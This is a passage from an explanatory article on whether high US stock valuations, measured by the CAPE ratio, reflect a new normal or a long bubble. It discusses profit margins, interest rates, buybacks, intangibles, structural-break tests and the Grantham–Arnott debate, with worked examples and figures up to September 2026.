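This objection has become more serious since 2023. The free cash flow yield has dropped sharply, although it is still fairly close to its postwar average. Heathcote pointed out in a podcast that the drop coincides with the surge of investment in AI data centres. If companies have to keep spending at this rate, they will lose the advantage that was supposed to justify a higher price-earnings ratio. If the spending is temporary, or raises profits enough to pay for itself, cash flow could recover.

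The argument also relies on profits that can't be attributed to labour or measured capital. Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025), in *Reconciling Macroeconomics and Finance for the U.S. Corporate Sector*, call these profits "factorless income", and some of them may come from monopoly power. In another article, Horwich puts factorless income at just over $1.34 trillion in 2024. The three economists value it at 26.37 times its yearly amount, so it accounts for $35.4 trillion of US companies' $81 trillion value. This valuation assumes that factorless income remains a constant share of corporate output. If new competitors or regulators permanently removed a quarter of it, companies would lose about $9 trillion in value, or 11%, even if investors kept paying the same multiple.

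### Will margins fall back?

High profits ought to attract competitors, who then undercut the companies that earn them. Workers who see large profits can ask for higher wages, and governments can raise taxes. Tariffs make imported parts more expensive, and companies that bring production home give up cheap foreign labour. All this suggests that margins should eventually fall.

Profit margins have fallen from high levels before, but the decline took decades. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann found that the margins of listed US companies were high in the 1950s, low in the 1980s and 1990s, and high again in recent years. Share values did not fall as far as margins, because listed companies' sales grew from about a third of US output in the 1950s to about half.

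So far there is little sign of another decline. US workers received 53.8% of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) reported a further drop in August 2026. It also quoted JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that the return on capital at non-financial companies was still unusually high in the first quarter of 2026, and higher than before the pandemic. If competition were reducing profits, this return should be falling.

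The official labour share is an imperfect measure because statisticians have to decide how to divide small-business owners' income between pay and profit. The Tax Foundation argues that changes in this division have contributed to the recorded decline. The objection doesn't apply to the 8-point fall that Atkeson and colleagues found, because they looked only at corporations, which report wages and profits separately.

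Tariffs have not stopped profits from growing either. The United States announced new tariffs on most of its trading partners in April 2025, and later delayed many of them. In the fourth quarter of that year, S&P 500 earnings were 13.0% higher than a year earlier, according to FactSet. Earnings grew 17.7% at companies that made most of their sales abroad and 10.0% at the rest, according to FactSet figures quoted by First Trust (2026). But profits might have grown faster without the tariffs, and moving factories back takes longer than a few quarters.

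An economist at the credit union Navy Federal told S&P Global (2026) that labour's share could reach new lows as more companies adopt AI, with the returns going largely to shareholders. This is plausible for companies that save on wages, but less clear for those that build the data centres, which need enough revenue to cover their costs.

Interest and taxes are a more predictable threat. Large companies borrowed at very low rates in 2020 and 2021, and they have to refinance this debt as it matures. In 2019, the companies in Smolyansky's sample owed 3.7 times their yearly EBIT at 3.7% interest, so about 14% of EBIT went to lenders. At an interest rate of 6%, lenders would receive 22%, and net income would be 10% lower. If the effective tax rate also went back from 15% to the 23% of 2016, the total reduction would be 18%, which would undo less than half of the gain since 1989.

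Smolyansky's forecast assumes only that interest and tax rates stop falling, not that such a reversal occurs. Profits can then grow only as fast as EBIT, which has grown more slowly than GDP since 1962, so real profits and share prices should rise by at most about 2% a year in the long run. Since the paper appeared in June 2023, the S&P 500 has gained about two thirds before inflation. Three and a half years is too short to refute a long-run forecast, but anyone who sold because of it has missed large gains.

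Return forecasts depend heavily on the future profit share. Suppose real GDP grows by 2% a year. If profits remain at 15.85% of GDP, they will also grow by 2%. If their share falls to 12% over ten years, still well above its 1982 level, they will shrink by about 0.8% a year. If they continue to outgrow GDP by 1.6 percentage points a year, as they have on average since 1982, they will grow by 3.6% a year and reach 31% of GDP by the late 2060s. A constant share seems the most sensible starting point, because margins have held up for a long time and the old causes of their growth are running out. A fall to 12% is a serious risk, and profits can't outgrow GDP indefinitely.

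Forecasters who rely on the CAPE might not notice a permanent fall in profits until years later. If the invented index's earnings dropped from 130 back to 100 for good, and its price from 2,080 to 1,600, investors would still be paying 16 times current earnings. But the ten-year average would still be 130 at first, so the CAPE would fall to 12.3 and the shares would look 23% too cheap.

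## Have interest rates, accounting and buybacks changed the comparison with the past?

US interest rates fell for most of the four decades after 1981, and investors often cite this to explain why shares cost more relative to profits than they used to. The argument depends on the discount rate. If investors require a yearly return *r*, a dividend *D* due in one year is worth *D* / (1 + *r*) today. If dividends grow at a rate *g*, the next one is worth *D*(1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*)², and so on. Each term is (1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*) times the one before. As long as *r* exceeds *g*, the endless series adds up to *D* / (*r* − *g*), which gives the formula that Pastor and Veronesi applied to technology shares:

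**price / dividend = 1 / (*r* − *g*)**

If dividends grow 3% a year and investors require a 7% return, shares cost 25 times next year's dividend. If investors accept 6% instead, they will pay 33 times. The price rises by a third, although the companies are doing no better.

However, anyone who buys at 33 times the dividend will earn only 6% a year. If the required return falls gradually over ten years, shareholders earn about 9.4% a year during that time, including 2.9 percentage points from the rising ratio. Returns therefore look best just before they drop to 6%, and investors who expect the past decade to repeat will be disappointed. Advisor Perspectives likewise argued in 2018 that if high CAPE ratios are the new normal, low returns are too.

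Campbell and Shiller gave a similar answer to the theory that baby boomers had pushed up prices because they were more willing to take risks than their parents. Stronger demand for shares raises their price without changing future dividends, so it lowers later returns unless demand is even stronger when the investor sells.

Falling interest rates don't always raise share prices. If a slowing economy lowers the required return from 7% to 6% and dividend growth from 3% to 2%, the price-to-dividend ratio stays at 25. In Japan after 1990, bond yields fell almost to zero, yet shares became cheaper relative to earnings for many years. The economist Richard Koo attributes this to a collapse in companies' long-term growth prospects.

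### Comparing shares with bonds

In July 1997, a Federal Reserve report to Congress compared the earnings yield of the S&P 500 (expected earnings divided by the price) with the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries). The analyst Edward Yardeni turned the comparison into a rule that shares are fairly priced when the two yields are equal. He called it the Fed model, although the Federal Reserve never adopted it.

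The Fed model mixes two kinds of return. A Treasury pays a fixed number of dollars, which lose value with inflation, whereas companies can usually raise their prices and profits along with inflation. Suppose Treasuries always yield 2 percentage points more than inflation. With inflation at 2%, they yield 4%, and the model implies a price-earnings ratio of 25. With inflation at 8%, they yield 10%, and the model implies a ratio of 10, even if companies' real prospects are the same.

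Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that investors do make this mistake, which economists call money illusion. They thought high inflation had made shares too cheap at the time. Campbell and Shiller pointed out in 2001 that the same argument implies shares are too expensive when inflation is low. Low inflation might therefore explain high prices without justifying them.

*Reexamining Stock Valuation and Inflation* (Sharpe, 2000) used surveys of analysts and professional forecasters to measure expectations. When expected inflation was one percentage point higher, the real return that investors required on shares was about one point higher too, which would lower prices by about 20%. Money illusion would produce this pattern. But Sharpe also found the same extra return in long-term Treasury yields, so investors may simply want more compensation for holding any long-term asset when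 inflation is high.

The Fed model has been close to useless for forecasting long-run returns. Ned Davis Research tested it in 2018 on 75 years of data and found that it accounted for 0.5% of the variation in ten-year returns, compared with 56.3% for the price-earnings ratio alone.

### The excess CAPE yield

Shiller, Black and Jivraj (2020), in *CAPE and the COVID-19 pandemic effect*, compared shares with bonds after adjusting both for inflation. Their measure, the excess CAPE yield, is:

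**1 / CAPE − (ten-year Treasury yield − average yearly inflation over the past ten years)**

*Making Sense of Soaring Stock Prices* (2020) explained the excess CAPE yield for a wider audience. In November 2020 the US CAPE was 33, which gives a yield of 3%. Subtracting the real Treasury yield of −1% gives an excess yield of 4%. The article concluded that shares were highly attractive relative to bonds, and that prices might not be as absurd as some people thought.

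| | Jan 2000 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2021 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 44 | 33 | 38 | 41 |
| 1 / CAPE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Real Treasury yield, using past inflation | 3.8% | −1.0% | −0.7% | about 1.6% |
| Excess CAPE yield | −1.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% | about 0.8% |

The reading for December 2021 comes from YCharts' *S&P 500 Shiller Excess CAPE Yield*, which gives a long-term average of 4.61%. The figure in the last column is calculated with the formula from the CAPE of 40.99 and the Treasury yield of 4.94% that Multpl reported for 17 September 2026. The excess yield was already low earlier that year. *Stocks seem expensive* (Farran, 2026) put it at 1.7% in January, and GuruFocus put it at 1.49% in mid-April.

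The 2020 judgement has held up well so far as a comparison of shares with bonds. The S&P 500 has more than doubled since then. A ten-year Treasury bought in November 2020 has paid about 1% a year, while consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter.

But the excess yield is only the difference between two returns, so it can be high when both are poor. It was high both in the early 1980s, when US shares were cheap and bonds paid a lot, and in 2020, when shares were expensive and bonds paid almost nothing. A 2021 article in Fortune criticized optimists for using the excess yield to dismiss concerns about the high ordinary CAPE.

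Its forecasting record is also less impressive than it looks. Shiller found in 2015 that the CAPE and real interest rates together accounted for 41% of the variation in how much shares later outperformed bonds. Part of that outperformance is easy to predict, because the return on a ten-year bond held to maturity is almost entirely known at purchase.

### After interest rates rose

Shiller and his two co-authors warned in 2020 that share valuations might have to adjust if bond yields rose. Yields rose from 2022 and share prices fell that year, but prices recovered while yields stayed high. In September 2026 the CAPE was slightly higher than in December 2021, and the excess yield had fallen by about three quarters.

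Even 0.8% is probably too high, because the formula uses inflation over the past ten years, which the surge after the pandemic raised to an average of about 3.3%. Investors can instead use the real yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Interactive Brokers (2026) did this in May and found an excess yield of only 0.5%. By late September, the ten-year TIPS yield was 2.86% (Tully, 2026). With a CAPE of 41, the excess yield was then about −0.4%.

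Tully makes a similar comparison using the past year's earnings.

| | August 2010 to December 2022 | September 2026 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings yield | 5.0% | 3.8% | – |
| Real Treasury yield | 0.6% | 2.9% | – |
| Difference | 4.4 points | just under 1 point | about 3.5 points |

If investors still demanded the long-run difference of 3.5 percentage points, the earnings yield would be 6.4%. The price-earnings ratio would then be 15.7 instead of 26.2, and share prices would be 40% lower. Prices would have to fall by about half to restore the difference of the 2010s. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also described the extra return on shares in the spring as well below its usual level. Most of this year's rise in real yields came after that.

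Low interest rates were a reasonable defence of high share prices in 2020, but they can't justify the prices of late 2026. Investors may be paying these prices because they now demand less compensation for risk, or because they expect profits to grow much faster than in the past. Expectations of faster growth would also help explain why real interest rates are high, and an earnings yield doesn't account for such growth. But anyone who uses faster growth to defend the prices has to show where it will come from.

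### Write-downs

If interest rates don't explain the high CAPE, the earnings figures might. Siegel (2016) argued in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* that changes in accounting rules had made reported earnings lower than they would have been under the rules of earlier decades. Companies now have to report a loss when certain assets lose value, such as a business they overpaid for, but they usually can't report a gain when such an asset rises in value unless they sell it.

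In the invented index with a CAPE of 25, earnings fell to 20 in year 5. If write-downs of 30 caused that slump, earnings without them would have been 50, average earnings would have been 57 instead of 54, and the CAPE would have been 23.7. The write-downs distort the CAPE for ten years, until year 5 drops out of the average.

Siegel preferred after-tax profits from the national income and product accounts (NIPA), which government statisticians compile by consistent rules. The CAPE predicted returns better with these profits, and its return forecasts were considerably higher. According to a 2016 Investing.com column, a CAPE that the Wall Street Journal calculated from such profits was about 19 in mid-2016, 12% above its 50-year average of about 17. Shiller's CAPE was then about 30% above its own 50-year average. The Journal's version had still been very high at the technology peak (39) and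 fairly high in 2007 (24).

Critics object that NIPA profits cover a different set of companies from a stock index. As Advisor Perspectives pointed out, they include the profits of every US company, public or private. If the companies in an index earn 100 and a start-up begins to earn 10, national profits rise by 10%, but the index's shareholders get none of the increase unless they buy shares in the start-up.

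Leaving out write-downs is not a good solution either. Advisor Perspectives noted that companies increasingly report "operating" earnings without them, but a company that overpaid for an acquisition has lost its shareholders' money. Crestmont Research's *Stock Siegel Shortfall* adds that, in the ten-year average, unusually high profit margins in other years more than offset the short collapse of 2008.

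Siegel wanted to keep using the CAPE. *Consistent CAPE Ratios*, on niepelt.ch, quotes his letter to The Economist, in which he called it "the best tool for predicting long-term real stock returns". His optimism in 2016 was justified, since the S&P 500 has more than tripled. But the write-downs of 2008 and 2009 had left the ten-year window by 2020, which should have lowered the CAPE. Instead, it rose from about 26 to about 40. Siegel's objection was serious in 2016, but it explains little of today's CAPE.

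### Buybacks

US companies used to pay out about 70% of their earnings as dividends, but in recent decades the average has been about 40%, according to *A Time Series Model for Three Asset Classes Used in Financial Simulator* (Sarantsev, Piotrowski and Anderson, 2025). They now spend much of the rest buying back their own shares. Shareholders who keep their shares receive lower dividends now, but they own a larger part of the company, so earnings per share grow faster.

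Buybacks make dividend yields hard to compare with those of the past. Campbell and Shiller accepted this objection but found the effect too small to matter much. Studies from the late 1990s suggested adding between 0.75 and 1.39 percentage points to the yield for buybacks, after subtracting the money companies raised by issuing shares. Even the largest adjustment would have raised the yield at the start of 2000 only from 1.2% to about 2.6%, still below its normal range of 3% to 7%.

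Buybacks could explain even less of the gap in 2026. In September, the dividend yield was 1.06% and the earnings yield was 3.8%, so even if companies had paid out all their earnings, shareholders would have received less than the old average dividend yield of 4.65%.

The effect on the CAPE is subtler. Buybacks raise it by speeding up the growth of earnings per share. Philosophical Economics' *A New-and-Improved Shiller CAPE* credits Siegel and the strategist David Bianco with noticing this first. The total-return CAPE removes the distortion by treating all past dividends as if shareholders had used them to buy more shares. Grove, Reyes and Sarantsev (2019), in *A New Valuation Measure for the Stock Market*, give the formula:

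**total-return CAPE = *V* / (ten-year average of *E* × *V* / *S*)**

*V* is the value of an investment with all dividends reinvested, *S* is the share price and *E* is earnings per share, all adjusted for inflation. The average uses each year's *E* multiplied by that year's *V* / *S*.

The next table compares two invented companies that differ only in how they pay their shareholders. They have the same price-earnings ratio and spend the same amount on new investment, and each company's total profits grow by 1.5% a year after inflation.

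| | 70% of earnings paid as dividends | 40% as dividends, 30% spent on buybacks |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Dividend yield | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Real growth in earnings per share | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| CAPE | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| Total-return CAPE | 24.7 | 24.7 |

The switch to buybacks raises the ordinary CAPE by about 6% but doesn't change the total-return version, which is always higher and so needs its own baseline. The effect on the ordinary CAPE may be smaller than 6%. Advisor Perspectives calculated that trend growth in real earnings per share rose from 0.8% a year before 1945 to 1.8% afterwards. At a constant price-earnings ratio, that change would raise the CAPE by about 4%.

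Grove and colleagues found that the two versions of CAPE have moved almost perfectly together since the 19th century. In January 2020 the total-return CAPE also indicated that the market was overpriced.

### Spending on intangibles

A company that builds a factory records an asset and spreads the cost over many years. If it spends the same amount on research, training or attracting customers, it usually has to deduct everything from profit at once. Critics of the price-earnings ratio argue that this makes modern companies look less profitable than they are.

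The size of the error depends on how fast the spending grows. Suppose a company spends 10 this year on software that it will use for five years. If it has spent 10 every year, spreading the cost over five years makes no difference, because a fifth of each of the last five years' spending also adds up to 10. If the spending has grown by 10% a year, spreading it gives a cost of only 8.3 this year. If the company reported a profit of 20, spreading the cost would raise it to 21.7, or 8% more.

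The economists Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott gave a much larger figure for the 1990s, estimating that corporate earnings would have been 27% higher if companies had counted such spending as investment. Campbell and Shiller were not persuaded, because nobody had shown that intangibles mattered much more in the 1990s than before. The models behind the argument fitted only recent data, and one implied that most US companies had negative intangible capital between 1980 and 1987. Stephen Bond and Jason Cummins studied 459 companies and found that spending on research and marketing did not justify the companies' share prices.

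A 27% correction would still have left the January 2000 CAPE of 44.9 at 35, more than twice its average. The case for a correction is stronger now than it was in 2001, because software and data have become more important, but the AI boom also creates an error in the opposite direction. Companies count data-centre chips as assets and spread their cost over the years they expect to use them. A $100 chip expected to last five years lowers profit by $20 a year. If it is obsolete after three, the true cost is $33 a year, and current profits are too high.

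### A different mix of companies

Technology companies usually have higher price-earnings ratios than banks or oil companies because investors expect them to grow faster. Shiller and his two co-authors suggested in their 2020 article that this may partly explain why the United States and China had higher CAPE ratios than Europe and Japan.

Suppose technology shares normally cost 30 times earnings and all others 15 times. If technology's share of total earnings rises from 10% to 35%, the normal ratio for the whole market rises from 16.5 to about 20, an increase of 23%. But this assumes that 30 times earnings is the right price for technology shares, and during a boom people usually disagree about whether investors' enthusiasm for them is justified.

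Changes in the index can also make the CAPE too low. For example, an index might hold two companies, each worth 100 and with average earnings of 10 a year, so the CAPE is 10. The index provider then replaces one of them with a software company that is also worth 100 but has earned only 2 a year. The conventional CAPE is still 10 at first, because its ten-year average includes the earnings of the company that left. The ratio would be 200 / 12, or 16.7, if it were calculated from the current members' own past earnings.

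*CAPE Ratios and Long-Term Returns* (Rui Ma and colleagues, 2026) corrects this mismatch by calculating a CAPE for each current member and weighting the results by market value. In the example, this gives 30, the average of 10 and 50. *CAPE Ratio (P/E10) Based on Index Component CAPEs* (LeCompte) reports that the new version had an out-of-sample R-squared of 57% for ten-year returns, compared with 47% for the conventional CAPE. Both scores are far better than those for monthly and yearly forecasts. But the predictions cover 1974 to 2024, which is only five separate decades, so the gap between the two versions could easily be luck.

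### How much the adjustments matter

Accepting most of these arguments at once would make shares look much less expensive, but still expensive. Reducing the September 2026 CAPE of 40.3 by 6% for buybacks and then raising earnings by 27% for intangibles brings it down to about 30. Raising the long-run mean of 17.39 by 23% for the change in industries gives a baseline of 21. The market would then be about 40% above normal instead of 132%. Advisor Perspectives took a similar view in 2018, accepting that the normal CAPE might be 20 or a little more, but not that any adjustment could make a CAPE of 32 look cheap.

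By contrast, Sarantsev and colleagues found the market reasonably priced and saw no bubble in 2025, when the CAPE was close to 40. Their measure adds up the yearly differences between the market's total return and its earnings growth, then subtracts the long-run trend, which the 2019 paper put at 4.67% a year. The measure stayed close to the CAPE until about 2000 and has remained near its own historical average since.

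The arithmetic of the measure largely explains this result. Subtracting earnings growth and the trend from the three-part formula for returns leaves:

**yearly change in the measure ≈ dividend yield + percentage change in the CAPE − 4.67%**

Dividend yields have averaged just under 2% since 2000, so the CAPE could rise by almost 3% a year without any increase in the measure. Over 25 years, that growth would double the CAPE, so on this measure a CAPE of 40 in 2025 is equivalent to about 20 in 2000.

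Grove and colleagues justify the allowance by the switch from dividends to buybacks. But buybacks raise earnings per share, and the measure subtracts that growth in full. The company in the earlier table that buys back shares always trades at 20 times its earnings, yet the measure would show it becoming 2.7% cheaper each year forever. The total-return CAPE handles buybacks correctly, and Grove and colleagues found that it predicted ten-year returns better than their new measure did.

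In January 2020 their measure indicated that US shares were underpriced, and shareholders have since earned returns well above the historical average. This success is a single forecast over less than seven years, though, and part of the gain came from a further rise in the CAPE.

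## How can a forecaster tell a new normal from a long bubble?

In January 2015 the US CAPE was 26.5, about 60% above its average since 1881 but only slightly above its average since 1990. A forecaster who trusted the longer average expected poor returns, while one who thought the normal level had risen in the 1990s saw nothing unusual. The next few years could not show which forecaster was right. Whether the market is in a long bubble or the normal level has risen, the ratio stays high, returns are good, and forecasts based on the longer average turn out too low. A forecaster can tell the two apart only once the bubble bursts, and even then only if the ratio stays down.

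The forecast depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The next table applies the three-part return formula to September 2026, using Leger's CAPE of 40.3, a dividend yield of 1.06% and real earnings growth of 1.5% a year. The long-run mean comes from Multpl's *Shiller PE Ratio*. The average since 1990 is about the same as the 20-year average of 27.5 that GuruFocus reports.

| CAPE after ten years | Yearly change in the CAPE | Real return per year | $100 becomes, after inflation |
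|---|---|---|---|
| 40.3 (no reversion) | 0% | 2.6% | $129 |
| 27.5 (average since 1990) | −3.7% | −1.2% | $89 |
| 17.39 (full-history mean) | −8.1% | −5.5% | $57 |

The two negative returns are slightly too low because falling prices would raise the dividend yield along the way. Using the newer baseline instead of the old one raises the return by more than 4 percentage points a year, but investors lose money under both. To expect even 2.6% a year, a forecaster has to believe that the normal level has risen a second time, to about 40, or that reversion will take more than ten years.

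### Looking for a break

Economists look for such shifts with tests for structural breaks. They pick a date, calculate the ratio's average before and after it, and measure how much better the two averages fit than a single one. Take eight yearly readings of 15, 17, 16, 16, 25, 27, 26 and 26. The squared errors around a single average of 21 add up to 204. Splitting the series after the fourth year gives averages of 16 and 26 and reduces that total to 4. Since nobody knows the right date in advance, economists try every date and keep the one that improves the fit most. Even a series without a break has a best date, so the improvement has to clear a higher threshold than it would for a date chosen beforehand.

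In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) applied such tests to US dividend yields from 1927 to 2004. The figures here come from their earlier version, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2006). The tests clearly rejected a single unchanging average, but did not clearly favor either one break in 1991 or two breaks in 1954 and 1994. With one break, the normal yield fell from 4.4% to 1.9%. With two, it fell from 5.3% to 3.7%, and then to 1.7%. Earnings yields broke at almost the same dates, and the typical price-earnings ratio rose from about 13 to 25. Lower dividend payouts explain less than a quarter of the fall in the normal dividend yield.

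They then compared each year's yield with the normal level for its own period, rather than with the average of the whole record, and used the result to predict the next year's return.

| | No break | One break | Two breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra return predicted when the yield is 10% above normal | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| R-squared | 4% | 10% | 22% |

A break can hide a relation, as an invented example shows. Suppose yields of 4% and 6% are followed by returns of 6% and 10% in the first period, and yields of 1% and 3% are followed by the same two returns in the second. Within each period, one more point of yield means two more points of return. But a single line fitted to all four observations has a slope of only 0.6, because yields are much lower in the second period and returns are not. In the real data, the slope was 0.235 both before and after 1991, but 0.094 for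 the whole record.

However, the evidence for a permanent shift is weaker when buybacks count as payouts. In that series, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found three significant breaks instead of one or two. The normal yield fell in 1957, rose by about as much in 1973, and fell again in 1990. A supposedly permanent change that reverses after sixteen years looks a lot like slow movement around an unchanged average. They acknowledge that no one can distinguish a permanent change from an extremely persistent one using a finite record.

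A break in the ratio also doesn't show what returns to expect afterwards. By their calculation, the 1991 shift could mean that the expected return, before adjusting for inflation, fell from 8.9% to 6.3% a year. It could equally mean that dividend growth rose from 5.0% to 7.5% a year, in which case their formula gives an expected return of about 9.6% both before and after the break.

### Measuring the new level in real time

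The higher R-squared depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in 1995 could not know the average yield for 1992–2004. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh therefore repeated the exercise with one-year forecasts from 1946 onwards and varied how much the forecaster knew.

| Forecast based on | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Average past return | 16.05% |
| Dividend yield, no breaks | 16.85% |
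| Dividend yield, breaks found and measured in real time | 16.46–16.80% |
| Dividend yield, breaks dated in real time but levels known in advance | 15.90% (one break), 15.12% (two) |
| Dividend yield, dates and levels known with hindsight | 15.58% (one break), 14.21% (two) |

A forecaster who knew the new normal levels of the yield, but had to work out in real time when the shifts had happened, could still forecast returns better than by using the average past return. A forecaster who also had to estimate the levels did worse than the average. Estimating the size of a shift was therefore a bigger problem than dating it. An investor who discovered in 2001 that the normal yield had changed in 1995 would have had six yearly observations from which to estimate the new one.

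Six observations are very few for a ratio that changes slowly. An average over six years can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to a rough calculation from the variability and persistence of the adjusted yields. If the CAPE averaged 25 over those years, its true normal level could be anywhere from 17 to 38, a range consistent with almost any view of the market. With the 35 years since 1991, the range around an average of 27.5 narrows to about 22 to 34. The narrower range excludes the old mean of 17.39, but it is valid only if the ratio now fluctuates around one fixed new level, which is the point in dispute.

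The estimate of the new level has held up well so far. The S&P 500's dividend yield has averaged just under 2% since 2000, close to the 1.9% estimated from data ending in 2004. But the yield in September 2026 was so low that, with dividends unchanged, prices would have to fall 44% to bring it back to 1.9%.

Later researchers also found unstable relations, but they don't all blame the size of the shift. *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence under Structural Breaks* attributes the poor real-time results mainly to the gap between a break and its detection. The standard procedure can't identify a break near the end of the record, so a forecaster keeps using the old average for years after it is obsolete. A different test substantially improved forecasts during this gap. The two explanations overlap, because someone who knows the new level will also recognise the shift sooner.

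*Break Risk* cites three more studies, from 2011 to 2014, that found an unstable relation between dividend yields and returns. Katsouris (2021), in *Predictability Tests Robust against Parameter Instability*, describes research in which predictors work only in certain periods, or "pockets". Katsouris also cites simulations in which standard tests for breaks in such relations had badly distorted error rates when the predictor moved slowly. Valuation ratios move slowly, so a break may be less certain than a highly significant test result suggests.

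### What a decade without reversion proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a forecaster should learn from a long wait. All the probabilities in this example are invented. At the start, the forecaster gives the old baseline an 80% chance of still being right and a new, higher one 20%. A decade then passes in which the ratio never returns to the old baseline. Such a decade has a probability of 10% if the old baseline is right and 60% if the new one is. (It is not 100%, because a crash could briefly push the ratio down to the old level anyway.) The updated probability of the new baseline is:

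0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.20 = **60%**

The old baseline drops from 80% to 40%. A forecaster who was fairly sure of it should now lean slightly the other way, but is far from certain. Other inputs lead to quite different conclusions:

| | Initial chance of new baseline | Chance of such a decade under the old baseline | Under the new one | Updated chance of new baseline |
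|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| More sceptical start | 5% | 10% | 60% | 24% |
| Undecided start | 50% | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Slower reversion | 20% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Very slow reversion | 20% | 50% | 60% | 23% |

The initial probability has to reflect what the forecaster believed before the decade began. A forecaster who chooses 20% after watching the ratio stay high for ten years, and then updates on those ten years, counts the same evidence twice.

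The speed of reversion matters as much as the starting belief, and estimates of it differ widely. Campbell and Shiller estimated that 81% of the gap between valuations and their old baseline remains after each year, which would leave 12% on average after ten years. Boudoukh and colleagues estimated 95.3%, which would leave 62%. At that rate, a decade above the old baseline would not be unusual.

The estimated speed of reversion depends on the assumed baseline. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found that the dividend yield's correlation with its value a year earlier was 0.91 if its average never changed, 0.77 with one break and 0.61 with two. Forecasters who believe in the old baseline therefore estimate slow reversion, so they expect to wait a long time for valuations to return to it and learn little from the wait. Those who believe the baseline has shifted estimate fast reversion, so they take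 the same wait as strong evidence for their view. Both groups are reasoning consistently, and more data of the same kind will only slowly bring them to agree.

For the same reason, a second decade without reversion is less informative than the first. If the two decades were independent, the second would raise the chance of the new baseline from 60% to 90%. But if the old baseline is right, the first decade suggests that reversion is slow, so the probability of another such decade is higher than 10%. If that probability is 40%, the chance of the new baseline rises only to 69%.

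### Grantham against Arnott

Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, had spent decades betting that expensive markets return to their old averages, but in the firm's letter for early 2017 he wrote that "this time seems very, very different" (GMO, 2017). The S&P 500's price-earnings ratio had averaged 13.95 before 1997 and 23.36 since, and the average profit margin had risen from 5.0% to 7.0% of sales. The market had stayed below its old trend for 26 years after the 1929 peak and for 14 years after the 1972 peak. After the technology bubble it barely touched that trend, and even the financial crisis pushed it below for only six months.

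Grantham attributed most of the increase in margins to lower real interest rates and higher debt. Competition should have forced companies to pass these savings on to customers, but he thought monopoly power, strong brands and political influence had allowed companies to keep them. He expected these conditions to fade slowly, so that valuations and margins would take 20 years to go two thirds of the way back to their old levels. In the meantime, shareholders would earn about 2.3% a year after inflation.

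His colleagues were not convinced. In *GMO's Six Impossible Things*, James Montier kept the rule that investors should distrust claims that this time is different. According to GMO's *Career Risk and Stalin’s Pension Fund* (2017), Montier expected a full return to normal within seven years. Ben Inker, the head of asset allocation, expected the same but allowed a 33% chance that the normal level had risen. Those seven years ended in 2024 with the CAPE above 30. If valuations are six times as likely to stay high that long when the normal level has risen as when it hasn't, as in the invented example, Inker's 33% should have become 75%.

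In a reply published by Advisor Perspectives, Rob Arnott and colleagues at the investment firm Research Affiliates accepted Grantham's account of why profits had risen. But they argued that higher profits justify a higher CAPE only if growth stays fast, and in US history fast growth over ten years had tended to come before slower growth. They also agreed that the old average was out of date. A rising trend line through the CAPE's history went from 12 in 1881 to 19 in 2017, and unusually steady growth and inflation might justify 23. The actual CAPE was 32, so the market was expensive on any of these baselines.

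The two sides were closer than their articles' titles suggest. Arnott's forecasts ranged from a loss of 2.8% a year, if valuations reverted fully, to a gain of 3.5%, if they did not revert at all. Grantham's forecast of 2.3% a year falls within that range. The two disagreed mainly about how fast valuations would fall.

Both forecasts have been far too low so far. Since 2017 US shares have returned roughly 10% a year after inflation. The rise in the CAPE contributed about 2.6 points of this, and growth in ten-year average real earnings about 6, compared with the 1.5 that Arnott and colleagues had assumed. They had calculated that a return of 5% a year would require a CAPE of 37 by 2027, which they called a heroic assumption. Share prices would have to fall by about 40% in real terms before the autumn of 2027 to bring the ten-year return down to even 3.5%. Grantham's forecast runs until 2037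 and would come true only if shareholders lost about 4% a year from now on.

Grantham soon became more worried. Grantham (2018) saw signs that the long bull market was entering its final "melt-up", and the S&P 500 has since risen to about 2.7 times its 2018 level. By June 2026 he was calling AI one of the biggest investment bubbles in history and expected it to burst within a few years, according to Wallstreetcn's *大空头“火力全开”2.0*. Inker now writes of a bubble too. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, he and Pease ask whether a growing supply of shares could end it.

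This is only partly a reversal, because a market can have a higher normal level and still be in a bubble. Grantham put the new normal CAPE in the mid-twenties. The market was moderately above that in 2017 and is now about 60% above it, at 40.3. He has also changed his mind about margins. 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026) reports his argument that the seven largest technology companies used to earn high profits from separate monopolies, but AI has now drawn them into the same expensive contest. He therefore expects the monopoly power that supported the new normal in 2017 to weaken.

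### Evidence that could separate the two

A high ratio fits both explanations, so a forecaster needs other evidence. If investors pay more because growth is permanently faster, earnings should keep growing faster than they used to. The growth since 2017 supports this view, and Arnott and colleagues were wrong to doubt that earnings could rise much further. But a boom can raise profits temporarily, because sellers of AI chips book the revenue at once while buyers spread the cost over several years. Grantham said in June that spending on AI had supported the profits of the largest technology companies. Earnings growth will be much better evidence if it continues after this spending slows.

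Even without a boom, faster growth takes a long time to detect. After ten years, earnings that grow by 3% a year are only 16% higher than earnings that grow by 1.5%, and an ordinary recession can hide a difference of that size.

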